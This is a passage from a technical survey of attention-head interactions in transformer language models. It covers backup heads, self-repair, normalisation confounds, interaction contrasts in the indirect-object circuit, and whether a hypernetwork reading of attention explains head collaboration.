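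The contrast is +1.512, the opposite of what backups would give, although the study calls the same-layer pairs redundant and points to the similarity between the two first-layer heads. At least one of the two separate removals must have done 1.12 or more of damage, and removing the other head as well undid part of it. The model therefore works worse with only one of the heads than with neither, and the cause must lie after that layer.

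### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later components that compensates for the loss of an earlier one. It was a surprise in the indirect-object circuit, where backup heads take over from the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

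$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore hide that the same head matters a great deal in some cases and not at all in others.

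In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and tested it on the indirect-object task. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is the backup pattern from the table, but for groups of heads instead of single heads.

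To test whether the backups' increased contribution helps preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, which shows that their response partly compensates for the loss of the name movers.

They also developed a way to find backups by comparing the effect of removing each head from the intact model with the effect of removing it after the name movers are gone. If we measure the effects in logits, the change equals $-I$ for the head and the whole group of name movers, including any interaction that involves several of them at once. The method needs two runs per head, plus two shared ones, instead of a run for every combination. Its final score compares the sizes of the effects across the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require knowing the correct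 answer.

This score ranked the documented backups above most other heads, with an AUC (the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head) of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model, because removing either changes nothing.

The label "backup" covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Their interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02, which makes them additive contributors. Head 10.2 fits the label better, because its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Under the same change, head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

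### Normalisation can imitate a backup

Some self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the divisor smaller, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with nothing after it but the final normalisation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

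Even a 2% change in the normalisation scale can matter. If the logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5 without any repair. With a scale ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.02\cdot10 - 1.02\cdot0.5 = -0.31$, so normalisation alone repairs almost two fifths of the loss. By one estimate, normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct contributions. Part of the rest comes from a few neurons that normally erase what the head writes, and erase less when it writes nothing.

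Normalisation can also create a nonzero contrast between heads whose outputs only add. Suppose the stream has length 4 in directions that don't affect the answer, head A adds 2 in the answer direction, and head B adds 1. Dividing by the vector's length gives 3/5 = 0.60 with both heads, 0.45 with only A, 0.24 with only B and 0 with neither. The contrast is 0.60 − 0.45 − 0.24 + 0 = −0.09, which looks like weak backup. If we divide by 5 in every run, the values are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the contrast is zero.

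Freezing normalisation at its normal values separates this effect from a response by other heads. When Gong and colleagues did this, the eight backups kept about 80% of their increase in effect, and the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Normalisation therefore doesn't explain the backups in this circuit, though it did add noise to the ranking.

### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

Heads whose effects add in logits usually don't add in probabilities. Suppose two heads each raise the correct answer's logit margin over its only competitor by 2, and together raise it by 4. The difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects is zero in logits, but in probabilities it depends on the starting margin.

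| Margin without the heads | Probability with neither | With one | With both | $I$ in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The same pair looks like mutually dependent heads in one prompt and backups in another. Accuracy can distort the result even more. In the divisibility example, the margin for the number 12 is 0.5 with both parts, −0.5 with only one and −1.5 with neither, so $I = 0$. The answer is correct only with both parts, so $I = 1$ for accuracy, but this doesn't show that either part changes what the other does.

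*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), compared the effect of removing ten heads together with the sum of their separate effects. It measured these effects by KL divergence, which expresses how far the output probabilities move. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.96 for one type of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others, which the study takes as evidence of dependencies between heads. But KL divergence grows with the square of small logit changes, so two heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction produce four times the divergence of either one, which is twice the sum of their separate effects, even if they don't interact. Ratios of this size are therefore weak evidence of dependencies between heads.

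Measuring the difference between two logits avoids these distortions but can hide additive contributions. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the usual measure for the indirect-object task, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", cancels everything that raises both logits equally. It therefore leaves out the components that make the model predict a name at all.

### What replaces the head matters

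Zeros, averages and resampled values can affect normalisation differently.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with resampled values, averages or zeros, on the tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. In another head of the same model, zeroing sometimes increased the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no other component followed the head.

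With resampling, the choice of the other prompt also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their effect when removed from a normal run, and then when restored in an altered run. If the heads' effects simply added up, the two rankings would be identical. They nearly matched when the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural (a rank correlation of 0.996) or swapped the two names in the indirect-object task (0.919). With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

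A small contrast can therefore mean that the altered prompt changed too little. When the names are swapped, one name still occurs twice, so the heads that detect repetition behave much as before. Using three different names removes the repetition and reveals how those heads depend on other heads.

### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

This circuit is the best test of the contrast because path patching had already established which groups of heads feed into which. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured pairs of heads on 1,000 sentences, using three unrelated names in the altered versions. They define a pair's interaction with the opposite sign, so their values are reversed here to match $I$.

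All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had a positive contrast, from 0.004 to 0.503. We would expect this if the S-inhibition heads depend on position information from the other three groups, as path patching had indicated. The nine heads in those three groups had almost no effect when restored alone in an altered run. Only one of them, head 5.5, ranked in the top 26 by this effect, but all nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers removed heads from a normal run.

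Name mover 9.9 shows the reverse pattern. Restoring the head in an altered run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while removing it from a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.294. So this head's individual effect varies almost ninefold depending on what the rest of the model is doing.

A negative contrast can also occur when one head depends on another, not only when one backs up the other. The negative name movers lower the logit difference, and they lower it less when an S-inhibition head is missing. Without head 8.6, the effect of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. That gives $I = -1.25 + 0.62 = -0.63$, even though head 10.7 depends on head 8.6. The simple reading fails here because head 10.7 has a negative effect, whereas both heads in the invented cases were helpful.

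The circuit also interacts with the heads outside it. Removing its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is removed. A circuit's importance therefore depends partly on which other heads are left active.

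### More than two heads

Testing pairs in the intact model can miss cooperation among larger groups. Suppose any one of three heads is enough, so performance is 4 unless all three are missing, when it is 1. Removing A, B or both leaves it at 4, because C is still there, and the contrast for A and B is zero. If we remove C first, the four values are 4, 4, 4 and 1, and the contrast is −3. We can measure this three-way interaction by comparing the two:

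$$I_{ABC} = I_{AB}(\text{C present}) - I_{AB}(\text{C absent})$$

Here it is $0-(-3)=3$. Larger groups work the same way, but ten heads already require $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs for each prompt.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. They argue that a single signed number for each pair of heads can't describe the pair's role. In the XOR of three bits, for example, the third bit decides how the other two interact. Averaging over the third bit cancels the interaction between the other two, even though the answer depends on all three. For each pair, they therefore find the most positive contrast across all combinations of the other heads, which they call synergy, and separately the most negative, which they call redundancy.

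| Groups that the two heads belong to | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

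The synergistic pairs from different groups all lie along known connections. The duplicate-token and induction heads both supply position information to the S-inhibition heads, so it makes sense that one can partly substitute for the other. These results agree with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, although the two studies used different methods to replace heads.

The results for heads in the same group are less clear. A caption in the paper describes such pairs as mainly redundant, but the paper's numbers show more synergy than redundancy. Each number is the most extreme of 256 values, one for every combination of the other eight heads, and taking the most extreme value tends to exaggerate small effects and noise. A pair can also score on both synergy and redundancy, as the name movers do.

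### Why pruning and correlation don't settle the question

Pruning studies measure how many heads one can delete without losing much performance. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a 2019 result that many heads are dispensable in this sense. This does not show that heads work separately or that most do little, because when one head backs up another, the model can lose either one, but not both, without performing much worse. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a head can also seem useless because another head suppresses it. Deleting a harmful head can even improve performance.

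The heads left after pruning may not show how the original model worked either. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output includes every member of an AND or ADDER gate but only one member of each OR gate, so searching for the smallest circuit discards the other members, which act as backups.

Heads that don't cooperate can still be correlated because they share input. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) assigns scores to pairs of heads in the first layers of BERT and GPT-2. Under the approximation it uses, a pair's score equals the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. This score is never negative and would be high for two heads that merely respond to the same word.

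Correlations can still help find candidates. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, assigned a discrete code to each head's output and looked for codes, or pairs of codes in different heads, that appeared only when the model could do the task. With as few as ten examples, this recovered the heads of known circuits as well as or better than most slower methods. But two codes appearing together doesn't show that one head reads the other's output. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by the statistical synergy between them, then takes the additional step needed by removing heads to test the ranking.

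### Minimal sufficient sets in Gemma

Another approach is to look for sets of heads that are enough for a task. Chowdhary and colleagues define a minimal sufficient head circuit as the smallest set of heads where restoring any $K$ of them recovers a given share of the performance lost when the whole set is removed. They searched Gemma-9B for these circuits, with $K$ set to 10 and the share to 25%, on three tasks: judging grammar, checking sums and checking answers to word problems.

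Their search first removes the heads from blocks of neighbouring layers to find the quarter of the layers that matter most. It then removes all heads in those layers and puts random subsets back. If the worst of ten subsets falls short of the threshold, the search discards that subset's heads. Otherwise it tries smaller subsets, until it reaches ten heads.

The score is the accuracy of a classifier that Chowdhary and colleagues fitted to at most five dimensions of the model's final internal state. Guessing would give 0.50. The thresholds below follow from their medians.

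| Task | Full model | Without the heads in the sensitive layers | Threshold for "sufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A set counts as sufficient for checking sums if ten of its heads bring the classifier to 66%, far below the full model's 99%. The classifier also shows only that the correct answer can or cannot be read from the internal state, and the model might not use that information when it answers.

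The heads for grammar were mostly in early layers, those for word problems were in both early and deeper layers, and those for checking sums were spread throughout the model. Some heads appeared in almost all of the 20 trials for a task, and these overlapped little between tasks. Other heads varied from trial to trial, and Chowdhary and colleagues suggest this variation may reflect several equivalent circuits.

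The definition favours interchangeable heads because any ten from the set must be enough. A circuit of twelve heads that all need each other wouldn't meet it, since no ten of them would work without the other two. We can therefore learn something about redundancy in the model from these sets, but not whether the heads in a successful group of ten compose, depend on each other or just have effects that add up.

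### From an interaction to a circuit

A non-zero contrast shows that the effects of two heads don't add under particular conditions, but not how the heads are connected. Head A could change what B reads, both could feed a third component, or the final normalisation could link their effects. Path patching can distinguish these possibilities. For heads in different layers, the experimenter can patch the paths from A into B's queries, keys and values separately. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so the experimenter can instead patch the paths from both heads into one later component, first separately and then together. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the interaction arises in that component or in how later ones use its output.

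Comparing a proposed circuit with other sets of heads shows whether a result is specific to that circuit, since any large enough disturbance can push a model into a range where effects no longer add. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of only 0.40 for finding the backup heads, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

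Sufficiency tests also benefit from such controls. Gong and colleagues added the eight heads their method ranked highest to a circuit without backups, and measured how far the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas with eight random heads it was 0.50. But a simpler method, ranking heads by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. Removing the heads chosen this way did more damage on unrelated text, so a small gap doesn't establish that a set contains the right heads.

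A proposed mechanism should also predict results that researchers didn't use to find it. Gong and colleagues tested their scores on new prompts in twelve cases, covering name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven cases, though the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the induction heads their method selected restored more of the missing behaviour than random heads did. The selected heads also did better than the next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in only five of the eight models.

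The additive account of factual recall can be tested the same way. It predicts that removing a subject head and a relation head together lowers the correct logit by the sum of their separate effects, including for facts not used to identify the heads. If the contrast between the joint effect and this sum stayed near zero whether or not normalisation was frozen, the heads' contributions would be independent in the sense the account requires. A consistent nonzero contrast that remained with normalisation frozen would point to an interaction outside normalisation. Freezing the attention patterns as well would show whether that interaction comes from the relation changing where subject heads attend.

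## Does explaining head collaboration require the hypernetwork reading?

The answer depends on whether "require" means that the hypernetwork reading is logically necessary, the best explanation, or useful. It isn't logically necessary, because an account of head collaboration can be complete without it. The evidence so far doesn't make it the best explanation of what trained models do. It has been of some use in finding mechanisms and building better layers.

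### An identity that holds for any heads

The identity behind the hypernetwork reading holds whatever the weights are, so it can't be evidence that heads cooperate. Suppose we put two heads in one layer, one from a model trained on English and the other from a model of the same width trained on chess games. They never trained together, so they can't have learned to cooperate. Every pair of positions still has a latent code with two entries, and the code still generates a matrix.

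The generated matrices also appear in work that treats heads as separate. Elhage and colleagues write a head as $A \otimes W_{OV}$, where the symbol $\otimes$ indicates that $A$ mixes positions while $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Adding up the heads of a layer gives

$$\text{out} = \Big(\sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\,x$$

We can write this operator as one large matrix with a block for each pair of positions. The block for positions $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_h A_{ij}^h W_{OV}^h$, which is the matrix $W_{ij}$ of the hypernetwork reading. We can calculate the same things from either grouping, so no fact about head collaboration logically requires the hypernetwork reading.

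The split into QK and OV circuits is also an identity that holds for untrained models, and it has been very useful, so holding for untrained models doesn't count against the hypernetwork reading either. Researchers accept the induction circuit because of what they found in trained models, such as matrices that copy tokens and heads whose removal sharply reduces in-context learning. The hypernetwork reading needs the same kind of evidence from trained models.

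### Collaboration that a latent code doesn't contain

The identity describes only one layer, but the best-established head circuits cross layers. Adhikari's two-layer model for the indirect-object task has one head per layer, so each latent code is a single number and the hypernetwork has nothing to combine. The two heads still collaborate through composition across the layers.

In larger models, the hypernetwork reading describes the result of composition but doesn't explain it. In "Ada Byron met Ada", the induction head's entry in the code for the final "Ada" and "Byron" is 0.97 with the previous-token head and 0.20 without it. The code reflects this change, but the earlier layer causes it. One could apply the reading to both layers and add an account of how the first layer's output enters the second layer's queries and keys, but researchers already call that composition.

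Some collaboration within a layer is also not captured by any single code. In the toy task where two heads had learned reversed orders of preference, the signal tokens 3 and 4 led the first head to attend to 3 and the second to 4. The code for attending to 3 is (1, 0), and for attending to 4 it is (0, 1). Each generated matrix is therefore one head's OV circuit, and the heads' contributions to the answer 3–4 are combined only when the layer sums over positions. Schug and colleagues allow for a larger value network that includes this sum. Its code would have to contain every head's attention weight on every position, so it would no longer be a short list of numbers.

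### The case for the reading

The hypernetwork reading is most natural when several heads attend to the same token. In the earlier example with three mappings, the code (1, 1) shows that the layer applies both heads' operations when D attends to A. A researcher who uses these codes would therefore be less likely to misread head 1 by studying it alone.

The hypernetwork reading also led to the testable prediction that models reuse codes when given new combinations of familiar tasks. The classifier results from Schug and colleagues' small models agree with this prediction.

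The hypernetwork reading also suggested new designs. HYLA came from asking what would happen if the value network were nonlinear. Schug and colleagues mention other possibilities, for example a normalisation that makes the entries of a code compete or keeps most of them at zero. They also compare attention to graph neural networks, in which connected nodes send each other messages. The hypernetwork produces the messages and the layer adds them up, which raises the question of whether another way of combining them would work better.

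The hypernetwork reading also suggests why a layer has several heads. Earlier studies found that removing all but one head from some layers after training does little harm to performance, and some researchers suspected that the extra heads mainly make training more stable. Schug and colleagues propose instead that the heads supply operations for the layer to combine. A layer that depends on one head might then be a case of module collapse, in which a modular system learns to rely on only a few of its modules. They don't test this idea, and backup heads would also make individual heads look dispensable.

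### Is the difference more than wording?

Other descriptions combine heads without mentioning hypernetworks, but they all use the object that Schug and colleagues call the latent code. The closest to the hypernetwork reading is the multitoken transcoder. It gives feature $f$ an attention from position $i$ to $j$ equal to the dot product $m_f \cdot z_{ij}$ of the feature's head loading vector and the latent code, so a loading vector is a direction in the space of latent codes. For example, with the loading vector (1, −1), the code (0.8, 0.1) gives 0.7 and the code (0.2, 0.9) gives −0.7. Effective subspace attention is also a weighted sum of the code's entries. Kamath and colleagues calculated per-prompt head loadings, which add up over the heads of a layer to the effect of $W_{ij}$ on one pair of features.

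The parameter subcomponents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* help explain how a code comes about, which the hypernetwork reading takes as given. For two tokens a given distance apart, each pair of query and key subcomponents always adds to the heads' scores in the same proportions across heads, so it pushes the layer's scores in a fixed direction.

The descriptions differ more in how they can fail. A transcoder has a reconstruction error, and Jermyn and colleagues could compare their transcoder with a version that allowed each feature only one head. The decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* fails if the model's output changes when supposedly unneeded subcomponents are removed. The researchers also used the subcomponents to edit the model by hand and change how it predicts emotions. The hypernetwork identity is exact, so it has no error to measure, and it doesn't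 specify which codes count as separate operations.

The hypernetwork reading adds the hypothesis that a layer solves new problems by recombining operations it has already learned. This is an empirical claim about trained models, and the evidence for it comes from models trained on a few artificial rules. Composition explains the circuits that cross layers, and loading vectors and subcomponents already describe how heads act together within a layer of a language model. The hypernetwork reading is therefore not the best explanation of head collaboration on the evidence so far, though experiments could change that.

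### Three proposed tests

The following experiments are proposals. The hypernetwork studies described earlier didn't run them.

The most direct test would transplant codes between inputs. Take two symbolic Raven problems that differ in one rule. In the recipient problem, the last row for one number is (6, 5, ?) and the rule is addition modulo 8, so the answer is 3. In the donor problem, the row is (2, 3, ?) and the number increases by 1 at each step, so the answer is 4. The experimenter runs the recipient problem with the donor's attention weights at the final token in one layer, and leaves everything the heads copy unchanged. If the code specifies an operation, the model should apply the donor's rule to the recipient's numbers and answer 6. An answer of 4 would suggest that the codes depend on the donor's particular numbers.

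The softmax makes each head's attention sum to 1 across source positions, so we can't change the code for one position alone without breaking that sum. In the earlier two-position example, the codes were (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9). Changing only position 1's code to (0.3, 0.6) would make head 1's attention sum to 0.5 and head 2's to 1.5. We therefore have to replace the codes for all source positions together, which is the same as replacing the attention patterns of all the heads.

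The comparison is with replacing one head's pattern at a time. If primes mark the donor's weights, the change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta\text{out}_i = \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} \big(A_{ij}^{\prime h} - A_{ij}^h\big)\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j$$

This is a sum over heads, so at the layer's output the single transplants always add up to the full one. The interaction contrast would measure any departure from that sum in the answer. In the banana example, one head's scaled output was enough to flip the answer, so a single head can sometimes determine a judgement. Transplanting a head with several behaviours, such as the line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied, would transfer all of them, so the two problems should be as similar as possible apart from the rule.

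Another test would ask whether directions in the code predict function better than individual heads. With enough data, a classifier that sees the whole code can't do worse than one that sees a single entry. A fairer comparison is between the best three heads and the best three weighted combinations of heads. Suppose two heads produce these codes under two rules:

| | One problem | Another problem |
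|---|---|---|
| Rule P | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Rule Q | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.5) |

No threshold on either head alone separates the rules, but the first entry minus the second does, since it is −0.2 for P and 0.2 for Q. Schug and colleagues trained their classifier on whole codes and report no comparison with single heads. Comparing the generated matrices would also help, because different codes can generate the same matrix. For example, the codes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) do so if the two heads have identical OV circuits.

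Another remaining test is to look for reused codes in pretrained models. An experimenter could choose tasks that share a step, such as finding the item that matches a description, and check whether a classifier trained on the codes from one task recognises that step in the others. Transplanting codes between the tasks would then show whether the model uses them the same way.

The nearest existing evidence comes from Jermyn and colleagues, who grouped their transcoders' features by loading vector and found clusters for induction in code, for locating the current token in its sentence or clause, and probably for predicting delimiters. Features in a cluster share an attention pattern but differ in what they move, so the model does reuse some combinations of heads. But the clusters varied widely in size and didn't divide naturally into a few kinds of operation.

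A single head can also reuse its operation in many contexts. Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. One that works on rhymes attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the sounds match, then copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies a word. The head attends to different places in different contexts, but its OV circuit does the same thing each time. Finding the same operation in several tasks therefore supports the hypernetwork reading only if the reuse involves combinations of heads.

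Average attention can't settle whether explaining head collaboration requires the hypernetwork reading, because it doesn't show whether heads act together on the same pair of tokens. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention each input position receives from each head, averaged over the positions that could attend to it. Suppose two later tokens could attend to the same earlier token through two heads, and each later token has a code listing its attention through each head. The averages are (0.5, 0.5) whether the codes are (1, 1) and (0, 0), where the heads always act together, or (1, 0) and (0, 1), where they never do.

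The table summarises what each account predicts for the three tests.

| Proposed test | Heads do separate jobs | The layer works through joint codes |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant all the attention patterns in a layer, then one head's at a time | One or two heads carry most of the change in rule | The full transplant changes the rule, and single heads do little or cause unrelated errors |
| Predict the function from a few heads or a few directions | Heads do about as well as directions | Directions do better, and each combines several heads |
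| Compare codes across tasks in a pretrained model | Individual heads recur, in varying combinations | The same combinations recur and still work when transplanted |

The results in the last column would show that the heads of a layer work jointly, but they wouldn't favour the hypernetwork reading over a description in terms of loading vectors, which predicts much the same for the first two tests. Recurring codes that still work when transplanted to a new task would support the hypernetwork reading more specifically, because the other descriptions don't include reuse.

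### Layers that let heads exchange information

*Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer, Lan and colleagues, 2020) changes the attention layer so that heads no longer work separately. It adds two small learned matrices to each layer. One mixes the heads' attention scores before the softmax, and the other mixes their attention weights after it. In the hypernetwork reading, the second matrix transforms the latent codes.

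The same layer also has a description in which the heads don't talk. Let $P$ be the matrix that mixes the scores and $R$ the one that mixes the weights. Each softmax then belongs to a head with the circuits

$$\widetilde W_{QK}^h = \sum_g P_{gh}\, W_{QK}^g, \qquad \widetilde W_{OV}^h = \sum_g R_{hg}\, W_{OV}^g$$

and the layer's output is the ordinary sum over these heads. An ordinary head in a layer with 24 heads might use 32 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, whereas these circuits can use all 768. Shazeer and colleagues make a similar point when they present standard and talking-heads attention as special cases of one general function, which has a full-size matrix for each head's reading and another for its writing. So talking-heads attention is either a set of narrow heads that exchange information or a set of wide heads that are built from shared parts.

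Their results fit the second description well. They trained models with 12 layers for reading and 12 for writing, and kept the number of attention parameters almost constant by narrowing the heads as they added more. The table gives log perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Heads | Width of each head | Standard attention | Talking-heads attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 1.695 | 1.659 |
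| 12 | 64 | 1.678 | 1.641 |
| 24 | 32 | 1.669 | 1.624 |
| 48 | 16 | 1.682 | 1.603 |

Standard attention gets worse between 24 and 48 heads, while talking-heads attention keeps improving. Shazeer and colleagues presume that keys of 16 numbers are too short to give a good match, a problem that mixing the scores would relieve. Standard attention with 24 heads of width 64, which doubles the parameters, reached 1.625, almost the same as talking-heads attention with 24 heads of width 32. The general function, with 12 full-width heads and six times the parameters, reached 1.586, the best result. Wider heads can therefore bring similar gains without any exchange between heads, but they need many more parameters.

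Using only one of the two matrices also helped. With 24 heads, mixing only the scores lowered the result from 1.669 to 1.652, and mixing only the weights lowered it to 1.636. The larger gain from mixing the weights doesn't favour either description, because the matrix that does this both transforms the hypernetwork's code and gives every head a wider OV circuit.

*Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) mixes the heads earlier. Its layer gives each head several new queries, each a learned combination of all the heads' queries, and forms new keys and values the same way. With four new queries and four new keys, one head can have up to 16 attention patterns. Every position appears four times in the softmax, each time with a different key and value, whereas an ordinary head includes it only once.

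They also prove a limit on standard attention. Suppose a text contains "Mary picked up the football" and "Mary went to the kitchen", and the question is where the football is. The model has to get from the football to Mary and then from Mary to the kitchen. If $A$ is a matrix that links related facts, $A$ covers one step and $A^2$ covers two. One layer of standard attention without a softmax needs at least $k$ heads to compute results for $k$ different numbers of steps at once, because each head has a single attention pattern. The number of heads the new layer needs grows only with $\sqrt{k}$.

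The theorem's limit applies to a single layer, and Duvvuri and colleagues note that adding layers is the other way to overcome it. Two ordinary heads in successive layers can follow two links by value composition. With training computation matched, the new layer improved results on a test of retrieving items from long texts by 10–20% over standard attention. After fine-tuning on reasoning problems, it did 5.8% better on one set of mathematics questions and 2.8% better on another.

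Other designs share less between heads or share it differently. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) adds small modules that share features between heads, and is meant to keep the heads specialised. The paper contrasts this with mixture-of-head attention, where a router selects heads for each token but the heads don't interact directly. In hypernetwork terms, switching off a head for a token sets that head's entry to zero in all the token's codes.

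Gains from these layers show that the standard design limits what a layer can do with a given number of heads or parameters, and that loosening the limit can help. They don't show how ordinary heads work, because each modified model learned its weights with the extra connections in place. If adding exchange between heads in the same layer improves a model, that isn't evidence that standard heads already have such an exchange, and it may even suggest that they lack something useful.

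Researchers have found ways to combine heads without the hypernetwork reading. Shazeer and colleagues were concerned about short keys, which led them to a layer that transforms latent codes years before Schug and colleagues described attention as a hypernetwork. Duvvuri and colleagues started from the view that heads are isolated from each other. The hypernetwork reading did lead to HYLA and to a testable idea about reuse.
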